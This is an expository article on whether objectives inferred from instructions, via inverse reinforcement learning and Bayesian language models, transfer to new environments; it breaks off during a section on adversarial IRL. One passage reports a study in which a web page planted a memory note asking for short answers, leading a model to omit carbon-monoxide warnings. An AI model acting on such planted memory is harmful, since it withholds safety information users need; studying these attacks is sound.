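# Do Objectives Inferred from Instructions Transfer to New Environments and Task Variants?

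## What does it mean for an objective to keep its meaning in a new environment?

An objective inferred from an instruction keeps its meaning in a new environment if acting on it there still gives the speaker what the speaker wanted. Many systems that follow instructions in ordinary language go straight from the words to the actions. Others treat the instruction as evidence of what the speaker wants, infer an objective from it, and store that objective as a list of numbers, a logical formula or a few lines of code. A household robot told on Monday to "take the cup to the sink and keep off the rug" could then use its stored objective on Tuesday in a different kitchen, with nobody there to repeat the request.

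### Environments, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has states (where the robot stands, where the cup is), actions (step, turn, grasp) and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action. Together these make up the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function scores states or actions, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features. One feature might be "on the rug", and its weight sets how much it counts.

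In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for a good policy, often by trial and error. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

To do that it needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. If it assumed that people always act perfectly, one clumsy step would be enough to rule out the true objective. The usual repair is the noisy-rational model, in which people tend to pick better options but not reliably, and an option becomes exponentially more probable as its reward goes up. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in essence, as

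P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how rational the person is. Take two routes whose totals differ by 5 points. With β at 1, the person is about 148 times as likely to take the better one; with β at 0.1, only about 1.6 times. Setting β too high does particular harm to the inference, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), since the machine then mistakes slips for preferences. The model has held up as a convention all the same: *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard account of human choice.

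### Reading an instruction as evidence

A sentence is a choice too, because the speaker could have said something else. Bayes' rule turns that into an inference:

P(objective | words) ∝ P(words | objective) × P(objective)

The last factor, the prior, is how probable the objective was before anyone spoke. The middle factor is how likely a speaker with that objective would be to say these words. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to people booking flights and represents the objective as a set of weights on carrier, price and other features. The rule doesn't require weights, and in *Language and Experience* (2025) the candidates are whole programs that describe how a game works and what it rewards.

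The middle factor is the hard one to supply because a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues map each sentence to the routes consistent with it and score the sentence by their average reward. More recent systems use a language model instead. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) prompts a model to role-play a person with each candidate goal in turn, and uses the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. A request for something sweet then counts in favour of cocoa and against noodles.

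### One errand in three notations

Suppose the robot has to store "take the cup to the sink and keep off the rug". The objective might be stored as weights of +10 for the cup in the sink, −5 for each rug tile the robot steps on and −0.1 for each step. The errand ends when the cup is in the sink, and standing still has no penalty.

The objective might be written as the formula "not on rug until cup in sink" in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for goals over time with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The standard "until" requires that the cup reach the sink at some point and that the robot touch no rug tile before then. Any run of behaviour either satisfies the formula or fails it.

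As a reward program, it might be this:

```
def reward(action, after):
    r = 0
    if action == "step":
        r -= 0.1
        if after.floor_under_robot == "rug":
            r -= 5
    if after.cup_in_sink:
        r += 10
    return r
```

As written, the program computes the same totals as the weights. Its programmer could just as easily have withheld the 10 points from any run that touched the rug, which would have made it similar to the formula. So we can't tell much about how strict an objective is from the fact that it is a program.

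The robot could be in either of two kitchens. In the first, there is a clear path around the rug. In the second, the rug fills a doorway, and every route to the sink crosses one rug tile.

| Kitchen | Plan | Total under the weights | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 14 steps around the rug | 8.6 | satisfied |
| Clear path | 8 steps, over two rug tiles | −0.8 | failed |
| Rug in doorway | 8 steps, over one rug tile | 4.2 | failed |
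| Rug in doorway | stand still | 0 | failed |

In the first kitchen, the weights and the formula pick the same plan, so an observer couldn't tell which one the robot had stored. In the second kitchen, the robot should cross under the weights, since 4.2 is greater than 0, but under the formula every plan fails. Even standing still fails, because the cup never arrives. The formula also doesn't rank the failures, so a robot that crosses one tile does as badly as one that walks back and forth on the rug all afternoon.

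The arithmetic also shows how little the first kitchen pins down. Any penalty above 0.3 points per tile would have sent the robot the long way round there. In the second kitchen everything depends on whether the penalty is below 9.2, in which case crossing pays, or above it, in which case the cup stays where it is. The −5 was one number from a wide range that all looked the same on Monday. (It also carries an exchange rate that the speaker never mentioned. The robot will cross a tile whenever doing so saves more than 50 steps, so in a large enough house the weights and the formula diverge even with a clear path.)

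The robot can't tell from the instruction alone which of the two the speaker meant. Someone worried about wear on the rug would probably prefer one footprint to an undelivered cup, but someone who has just varnished the floor and laid the rug over it to dry would not, and both would say the same sentence. Bayes' rule shows the difficulty. Suppose the speaker is either indifferent to the rug, reluctant to have it walked on (−5 per tile), or strict (−100 per tile), with prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that these speakers would add "keep off the rug" 5%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. After hearing the words, the robot should assign about 8% to the indifferent speaker, 67% to the reluctant one and 25% to the strict one. The words make indifference unlikely but barely change the odds between reluctant and strict, which go from 3 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. These numbers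 are invented, but whenever two kinds of speaker are equally likely to use the same words, the robot has to rely on its prior to choose between them.

### What can change, and what can fail

"A new environment" can mean several things. The layout may change, as when the rug moves to the doorway. The dynamics may change, as when a wet floor sometimes makes the robot slide sideways, so a path alongside the rug risks taking it onto the rug. The available objects may change, so that there is a mug instead of a cup, or a doormat, or a sleeping cat that the speaker had no reason to mention. Or the request itself may change in a familiar kitchen, to "take the plate to the dishwasher", which is a task variant. The destination has then clearly changed, but the rule about the rug may or may not still apply.

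Not all papers divide the changes this way. *Explore-Go* (2024) classes tasks that alter the reward as multi-goal reinforcement learning, and tasks that alter the dynamics or the camera images as "sim-to-real" transfer, the move from a simulator to a physical robot. Theoretical papers often count layout as part of the dynamics, which makes formal sense because a moved wall changes where a step forward leads. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also counts the starting position as part of the dynamics. Separating the kinds of change still helps in reading experiments. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues trained a system on commands such as "move the cup to the bathroom" in simulated houses. They ran one test with new combinations of objects and places in the same houses and another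 in houses the system had never seen, and a system could pass the first test but do badly on the second.

When the robot does end up on the rug, the fault may lie in the inferred objective, the grounding or the policy. The objective may be wrong, for instance because its penalty is too small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) uses "grounding" for the correspondence between language and features of the environment, which breaks if the robot's vision labels the new rug as bare floor. If the objective and the grounding are both fine, the policy may be poor. The robot may plan badly, or it may competently pursue some other goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

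Fu and colleagues ran into the first two faults and the plainer version of the third. Some of the reward functions they learned gave the agent credit for reaching the destination even if it hadn't put the object down. Others misidentified objects or rooms. And an agent learning by trial and error often failed with reward functions that an exact planner could use well. An observer would see only a failed task in each case, but a better model of the speaker would help only with the first fault.

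### Measuring transfer

Arora and Doshi conclude that one should measure transfer by comparing values, meaning the totals that the policies earn under the true reward. They explain that comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number is misleading. Doubling all three weights in the kitchen moves the numbers far apart but changes no choices, while a small error at one state can change behaviour completely. Comparing policies state by state is not much better, because two policies may differ only at the edge of the rug, and that may be the only place that matters.

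Suboptimality applies this idea to a new environment. Villin and colleagues define it as the difference between two totals, both scored under the speaker's true reward in that environment. The first is the highest total that any policy could earn. The second is the total earned after re-optimising, which means computing the best policy for the inferred objective in the new environment. Transfer is successful if the difference is small. (Their totals include a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, which the kitchen sums leave out.) Because the definition assumes that re-optimisation works, it separates mistakes in the objective from mistakes in planning.

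In the doorway kitchen, a robot that stores the −5 penalty but serves a strict speaker crosses the rug and earns a true total of −90.8. Standing still would have earned 0, so the robot's suboptimality is 90.8. The reverse mistake, a strict robot with a reluctant speaker, has a suboptimality of only 4.2. In the clear-path kitchen, both mistakes have a suboptimality of 0. How well an objective transfers therefore depends on the set of environments, so Villin and colleagues take the worst case over that set.

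The unequal penalties also affect what the robot should store. Given the earlier probabilities of 67%, 25% and 8%, the reluctant speaker is the best single guess, and that speaker would want the robot to cross the rug. But averaged over all three speakers, the reward is about −19 for crossing and 0 for standing still. A robot that stored only its best guess would cross the rug, because it would have discarded the other two possibilities.

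Measuring suboptimality requires knowing the true reward. Researchers can specify that reward in a simulation, but with a real speaker they usually have to use a cruder measure, such as the share of errands completed.

### The case for storing rewards

The idea that a reward should transfer better than a policy dates from the beginning of IRL. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out algorithms for the problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi relay Russell's reasoning that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward as good as before. Fu and colleagues give the example of the command "go to the fruit bowl". A fruit bowl detector works as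 a reward in any house, whereas a policy needs a different plan for each one.

This is hard to dispute for the speaker's true reward, but the robot only has an inferred reward, and many rewards fit the same evidence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this leaves it unclear whether a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards that explain a person's behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This can happen through reward shaping, which adds terms that leave the best policy unchanged in one environment but may change it in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*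 (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of human behaviour, transfer isn't guaranteed even when the new dynamics are close to the old. By November 2026, Villin and colleagues were hedging the earlier claim, saying that a reward can transfer "in principle".

The testable claim is that re-optimising an inferred reward in a new environment loses less true reward than reusing the old policy there. Even where that holds, the robot has to plan or practise again in every new kitchen, and Fu and colleagues concede that someone without the time or a safe way to do that may have good reason to prefer a policy.

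## What does an instruction reveal about what the speaker wants elsewhere?

People usually choose an instruction for the situation they are in, so it can be weak evidence of what they would want in another. "Go left around the table" works in one kitchen but may mean nothing in another. "I don't want dirt on the rug" is less useful for deciding where a robot should step now, but it still applies after someone moves the furniture. What the robot should store therefore depends partly on whether the speaker was thinking beyond the current room, and speakers rarely say whether they were.

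### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled the choice between giving an instruction and giving a description, using a guide who advises a mushroom picker. In their terms, an instruction names an action, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", and a description states the value of a feature, such as "green is worth +2". The guide knows what every feature is worth and can see the first patch the picker will visit, but not the later ones.

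The horizon, H, is the number of patches the picker will visit, counting the first. The guide values an utterance at

(1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The present reward is what the picker can expect to earn in the visible patch after hearing the utterance. The future reward is the picker's average reward over all possible later patches. At a horizon of 1, only the visible patch counts, and at a horizon of 4, it makes up a quarter of the value. Sumers and colleagues treat the horizon as a measure of autonomy, since a picker with a long horizon makes most choices unsupervised.

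The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 points, red adds nothing and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 point, a solid surface adds nothing and stripes subtract 1. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, which makes 84 possible patches.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped red one (−1), and the picker is a literal listener, who takes utterances at face value. If the picker hears an instruction, they take the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise pick at random. If they hear a description, they assume nothing about the other features and usually pick the mushroom that now looks best. The guide's options then have the following results.

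| Utterance | Present reward | Future reward | Value at H = 1 | Value at H = 2 | Value at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is perfect in this patch but does little afterwards, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom and the picker guesses in the rest. The remark about green is useless here, where everything is red, but 64 of the 84 patches contain something green. So a guide with a horizon of 1 should give the instruction, and a guide with a horizon of 4 should talk about a colour that isn't even in view. At a horizon of 2, describing the spots is the best of the three. (A lie would do better still. "Spotted is worth +2" has a value of 0.82, because the picker then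 hesitates less.)

### Working back from the words to the reward

A pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the feature weights that would have led the speaker to choose this utterance over the alternatives. The method is similar to inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of the true one.

What the listener infers depends on the horizon they assume the guide has. If they assume a horizon of 1, "take the spotted red one" shows only that this mushroom is better than the other two in the patch, and the value of green remains unknown. If they assume a horizon of 4, they expect the advice to hold in unseen patches and might conclude that red mushrooms are good in general. The listener can also treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the weights. Guides tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when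 it is long, so the form of the sentence is evidence of how far to generalise it.

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who played the guide and chose their utterances from menus. Each advised 28 tourists, for 2,772 utterances in total. Each tourist's itinerary showed zero, one or three further patches, which correspond to horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Participants mostly gave instructions when the horizon was 1 and descriptions when it was longer, as the model predicts.

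The researchers then ran different listeners on the same utterances and computed each one's average reward across all possible patches. Picking at random would earn 0 and picking perfectly would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79. The listener that inferred the horizon and the weights together earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 of a listener that knew the true horizon. The researchers attribute this to participants not following the theory exactly, so the true horizon was a slightly misleading guide to how they spoke.

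Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions. It raised the average score by 0.42 points when the participant had given an instruction and lowered it by 0.07 when the participant had given a description. The gain is partly due to the weakness of the literal listener, which can only choose at random when the mushroom named in the instruction is missing. The loss on descriptions arose because the pragmatic listener is built to assume that guides exaggerate when that helps, while the participants nearly always told the truth. Given "spotted is worth +1", it therefore puts real weight on a value of +2.

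Following the instructions more closely wouldn't have helped, because about 57% of them named something other than the best kind of mushroom, presumably because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A listener that keeps following such an instruction will pass over better mushrooms later.

A listener does worse if it assumes a horizon that is too short or too long. In the experiment, a listener that always assumed a horizon of 1 earned 0.83, because it ignored information that participants had meant to be general. One that always assumed a horizon of 4 earned 0.91. This is weak evidence for always assuming a long horizon, because about two-thirds of the utterances came from participants who had been told that more patches would follow. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a shorter paper based on simulations, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues found that when every speaker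 cares only about the present patch, a listener that assumes a longer horizon does worse than a literal one. A household robot probably hears many requests that are only about the task at hand.

### Booking flights in ordinary language

While the mushroom guides chose from a menu of 25 utterances, Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages that people typed in their own words while playing a game called FlightPref. One player, the user, received a hidden set of weights on eight flight features. In each of six rounds, the other player, the assistant, had to book the user's preferred flight from three new options. The assistant could guess or ask for another message, and both players earned more if the assistant guessed correctly without asking. Users therefore had a reason to explain their general preferences as well as identify the best flight in the current round.

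The model has a term for each purpose:

P(words | weights) = α × P_action(words | weights, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | weights)

P_action is the probability that a user with these weights would use the words to point to the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that the same user would use them to describe the weights, whatever the options. The mixing weight α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. It plays a similar role to 1/H in the mushroom model, but a mushroom guide looks for one utterance that serves both purposes, while each message here is chosen for one purpose or the other.

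Setting α to 1 gives a model that learns only from the flight the user indicated. Lin and colleagues use this model to represent earlier work, such as Fu and colleagues', which recovers rewards from demonstrations paired with commands. Setting α to 0 gives a model that learns only from the description. The full model uses 0.5 throughout.

The researchers tested whether the inferred weights would pick the user's best flight from new sets of three, where guessing is right one time in three. Accuracy was 52.8% using actions alone, 57.8% using descriptions alone, and 59.1% using both. An assistant that knew three randomly chosen weights exactly and nothing about the other five would reach 60.2%, so a few messages were about as useful as knowing three of the eight preferences. The test used the 91 games with the highest scores, so these results are for good communicators.

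Adding actions to descriptions yields a small but statistically significant gain of 1.3 points. The gain grows over the rounds. Users tend to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, while each new choice of flight also gives some information about unmentioned features.

### "The cheap JetBlue flight"

Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who likes "the cheap jetblue flight". The user may have a lasting preference for JetBlue, or may have named the airline only to identify one option.

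Suppose the other two flights are expensive and belong to other airlines. A JetBlue loyalist who also likes low prices would choose the cheap JetBlue flight, and so would a bargain hunter who doesn't care about airlines, so the choice alone can't distinguish them. Suppose also that the two kinds of speaker are equally likely beforehand, and that either would use these words 10% of the time when pointing at the flight. When describing their tastes, the loyalist would use them 30% of the time and the bargain hunter 2%. The probability that the speaker is a loyalist is then 50% with α at 1, 77% with α at 0.5 and 94% with α at 0. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the inference can depend on α when the words and the flights stay the same.

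The strength of the evidence also depends on which flights were available. If there had been an equally cheap Delta flight, the speaker would have needed to name the airline to identify the chosen flight, so the name would be weaker evidence of a preference. But the choice itself would be stronger evidence, because the speaker would have passed over the similar Delta flight.

A fixed α can't adapt to any of this. When Lin and colleagues picked whichever of the two simpler models did better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. Picking that way requires knowing the true weights, so it isn't a usable method, but the result shows how much room there is for improvement. One possible method is to infer the speaker's purpose from each message, as the best mushroom listener does.

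### What these experiments leave out

Both studies make the problem easier than it would be in a kitchen. The mushroom listeners are given the meaning of every word. The flight model has to learn the meanings and picks the flight the user meant only 74% of the time, so some of its evidence about preferences is wrong.

The rewards are linear (weighted sums of features), so they can't represent someone who minds a stopover only on short trips unless a designer has already made that combination a feature. Each choice is also a single step, so picking a mushroom doesn't change which patch comes next. A robot that steps on a wet floor, however, may be unable to stop where it wants.

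The preferences are artificial as well. The researchers assigned them to the participants and drew the flight weights at random, so the model couldn't use the fact that most people like cheap flights. The speakers also knew how many choices lay ahead, or at least that more were coming, whereas someone who asks a robot for a cup of tea may not have thought about later choices.

### Language models and lasting preferences

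Work from 2025 and 2026 has made grounding easier and improved the inference, but has also shown that language models are poor at judging how far a preference extends.

*QuickLAP* (2025) uses a language model to turn a free-form remark into evidence about feature weights, and combines that evidence with a physical correction of the robot's movement. The language model marks which features the remark concerns, and the physical correction counts for more when the model's confidence is low. The mushroom and flight models spell out how people produce their remarks, but QuickLAP's designers considered this infeasible for free-form remarks.

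Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the flight task to test how well assistants infer a simulated user's tastes from the flights the user chooses, with no description of those tastes. After five rounds, exact Bayesian inference predicted 81% of new choices and human participants predicted 47%. Eight language models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted between 37% and 58%. Training three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian assistant raised their accuracy to between 68% and 76%, and some of the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. Training them on the user's actual choices helped less.

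One reason may be that models don't use all the information they pick up. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of one of these models. The version trained on correct answers held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations.

The simulated users in this task have the same preferences in every round, so the assistant never has to decide whether a preference applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can make that decision. One of its simulated users wants a paper to stress classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. Given eight earlier conversations, a model has to work out what the user will want in a new one. None of the ten models tested, all from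 early 2025 or before, got above 50% precision (the share of a model's inferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of the user's wishes that it found).

Newer models still have trouble judging when a preference applies, even when they are told the preference. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference should affect the answer in only one. The models answered both appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

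Those figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because Lu and colleagues left out answers that offered one option for each case, which some users would be happy with. When the models only had to choose among four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, which is still far from reliable given that they didn't have to infer the preference.

Part of the problem may be how assistants store what they learn. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations and asked open-ended questions on the same topic in a different scenario. When the model could read the full conversation history, its answers were about as varied as with no history at all. Five memory systems, which retrieve selected material from that history, reduced variety by about a third on average. In one example, GPT-5.6-Luna named four different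 musicians over ten tries without memory, but with four of the five systems it recommended Pat Metheny every time. Summarising can't be the only cause, since the system that retrieves the original wording also reduced variety, by 23%. Three of the four systems that rewrite conversations into notes reduced it by 40% or more. A note that someone likes Pat Metheny doesn't show what they were doing when they mentioned him.

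Applying a preference too broadly does little harm when it narrows a range of musicians, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined how a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" affected answers to questions such as where to put a generator during a power cut. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. A web page had planted the note, but it acted much like a request from the user. A Gemini model left out critical safety information 65% of the time, up 43 percentage points. The increase was smaller for DeepSeek and GLM models, and there was no change for two others, which rarely or never saved the note. Someone who asks for short answers about recipes is almost certainly not asking for safety warnings to be left out.

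An assistant could ask the user how widely a preference applies. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) lets agents ask users about "standing rules", which it defines as long-term preferences that settle a recurring decision across future tasks. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, so the agent has to judge which ones are worth asking.

Some questions reveal more than others about how widely a preference applies. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, consider someone who bought a desk to fit a temporary workspace. An assistant might use that purchase to inform no later recommendations, only those for the same workspace, or those for any furniture the person buys. Asking whether it should suggest a matching shelf doesn't distinguish between the last two possibilities, but asking about furniture for a new home does. People may also misjudge the scope they have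 chosen. In a pilot with 20 of the researchers' friends and classmates, each participant picked a rule and saw one example of what it allowed and one of what it blocked. Ten then mispredicted, or weren't sure, how their rule would apply to a lamp for the workspace or a bookcase for a new apartment.

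## Why can a learned reward fail when the dynamics change?

A learned reward can explain everything a person did in one environment and still lead to the wrong actions in another, because it may encode facts about how the first environment worked. This can happen even when the person wants the same thing everywhere, and more data from the first environment doesn't help.

### Two explanations of one choice

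Suppose a robot starts in state S and has two actions. Action a leads to state G, which is worth 1 to the person, and action b leads to state N, which is worth 0. The run then ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.9, so G is worth 0.9 from S.

A person controlling the robot prefers action a. One learner explains this with the reward "1 at G". Another stores a reward of 0 for action a, −0.9 for action b and 0 everywhere else. Both rewards favour a by the same margin, so with β = 1 the noisy-rational model predicts under either reward that the person will choose a about 71% of the time. Even the person's mistakes therefore can't be used to tell the two rewards apart.

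Now swap the effects of the two actions, so that a leads to N and b leads to G.

| Environment | Stored reward | Value of a | Value of b | Choice | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 at G | 0.9 | 0 | a | 0.9 |
| Training | −0.9 for b | 0 | −0.9 | a | 0.9 |
| Swapped | 1 at G | 0 | 0.9 | b | 0.9 |
| Swapped | −0.9 for b | 0 | −0.9 | a | 0 |

The second learner has a reward function and can re-optimise for it in the new environment, but does no better than a robot that copied the person's actions.

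### Reward shaping

The −0.9 comes from a well-known way of altering rewards. Designers often add bonuses to help an agent learn faster, such as a point for each step towards the sink. A careless bonus can backfire. If stepping away from the sink costs nothing, the robot can earn points forever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form is

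γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ (phi), the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding this term to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. (If the run ends, the end state's potential must be 0.) The robot can't change where it started, so the bonuses give it no reason to act differently. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

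The reward "1 at G" becomes the penalty on b if we set each state's potential to its value, so that Φ(G) = 1, Φ(N) = 0 and Φ(S) = 0.9. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for a, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for b, and 1 − 1 = 0 at G.

Shaping is safe under any dynamics, but the shaping term depends on where the robot lands. A learner that stores one number per action has to fill in the landing state from the training environment, so a penalty of 0.9 for landing in N becomes a penalty of 0.9 for taking b. If it had stored the penalty for landing in N, it would have chosen b after the swap. Once an action leads somewhere else, the old numbers are no longer a shaped version of the true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make the same point about rewards attached to actions in general in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

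### How much one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards a learner can't tell apart. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics and knows how often the person takes each action in each state, which is more than any real learner could know. They also assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ, which gives much the same behaviour as the noisy-rational model. The rewards that explain a policy π are then all those of the form

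reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × (expected v(s′)) + v(s)

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is what the states are worth under that reward. The behaviour gives no information about v.

A policy doesn't contain enough information to determine the reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward function has 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of v, one for each state.

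Setting v to 0 everywhere leaves λ log π(a|s), a reward for doing whatever the person tended to do. This reward fits the training data perfectly but contains no information about the person's goal. Even more rewards fit if the learner knows only which action is best in each state, and not how often the person chooses it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

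Cao and colleagues cite an earlier version of this problem from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy can't predict their behaviour under another, because their decision rules change with the policy. Unless a learner can observe the same person in a second environment, it has to restrict the rewards it considers.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

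Fu, Luo and Levine chose to restrict the learned reward to states. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two things against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert, and the other is a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
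2. Train the discriminator on these steps and the expert's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward.
4. Improve the policy on that reward.

The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

The method can compute π(a|s), the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, so it only has to learn f. The policy's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). If the policy takes an action too often, π(a|s) is larger than exp f, so the reward is negative and the policy learns to take the action less often.

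When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish between them, so D is ½ everywhere. Then exp f equals π(a|s), so f is the log-probability of the expert's action. This is the imitation reward again, with v = 0. Fu, Luo and Levine call this reward "heavily entangled" with the training environment and don't expect it to transfer.

Their solution is to split f into two parts:

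f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part has the form of a shaping term so that it can absorb the shaping and g can represent the reward. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h.

In the first example, f is 0.9 higher after training for the step from S to G than for the step from S to N. The reward term g(S) is the same for both steps, so the difference must come from the shaping term, which requires h(G) to be 1 higher than h(N). There is only one possible step from G and one from N, so f must be 0 in both, which requires g(G) to be 1 higher than g(N) as well. The learned reward is therefore 1 higher for G than for N, so the learner picks b after the swap.

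### When a state-only reward is safe

Fu, Luo and Levine define a learned reward as disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. This standard is strict, because a reward that leaves the speaker only slightly worse off in one environment fails it just as a disastrous reward does. Fu and colleagues left a graded version, based on suboptimality, to later work.

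Their guarantee also requires the training environment to be what they call decomposable, meaning that all its states are linked to each other. Two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. If one state is linked to a second and the second to a third, the first is also linked to the third.

Suppose a robot on a chessboard floor must move to a neighbouring tile of the other colour at every step. White tiles are then linked to other white tiles, and black tiles to other black tiles, but no link joins the two colours. Suppose we also add 9 to the reward on every white tile and subtract 10 on every black one. With γ at 0.9, each gain of 9 cancels with the loss on the next tile, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the task has no end, the change doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, so we can't detect it by watching the robot.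 But a robot that can stand still may stop on a white tile and collect the extra 9 at every step. If the robot could also stand still in training, each tile would be linked to its neighbours and the added rewards would no longer always cancel out.

Theorem 5.1 is the positive result. If the true reward depends only on the state, the training environment is decomposable, and the learner finds a state-only reward that produces the right policy there, then that reward is disentangled under all dynamics. The proof starts from the fact that both rewards give the same policy. In any state, the values they assign to actions can therefore differ only by an amount d(s) that is the same for every action. Since the value of an action is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, this gives

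learned(s) = true(s) + γ × (expected d(s′)) − d(s)

Only the middle term on the right could depend on the action, and it can't, because the rest of the equation doesn't. So d must be the same in every state the robot could reach next. Because the states are linked, d is then constant across the whole environment, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless in a task that never ends, but it may matter in an errand that ends when the robot arrives, because an extra point per step would reward the robot for taking longer.

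Theorem 5.2, meant as the converse, states that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses a loop in which the agent leaves state S for A or B and then returns, receiving a reward if it returns from A and a penalty if from B. Moving the reward and penalty to the actions that leave S changes nothing in training, but if the two actions are then swapped, the agent collects the penalty forever.

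As worded, the theorem is too strong. Ng and colleagues' result shows that the true reward plus a shaping term is safe under all dynamics, even though it depends on the next state. The loop shows only that attaching a reward to actions can be unsafe. Still, restricting the learner to states is a sensible precaution. In the first example, a never led to N during training, so a learner without this restriction could give that step any reward.

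### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine first tested the method in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward.

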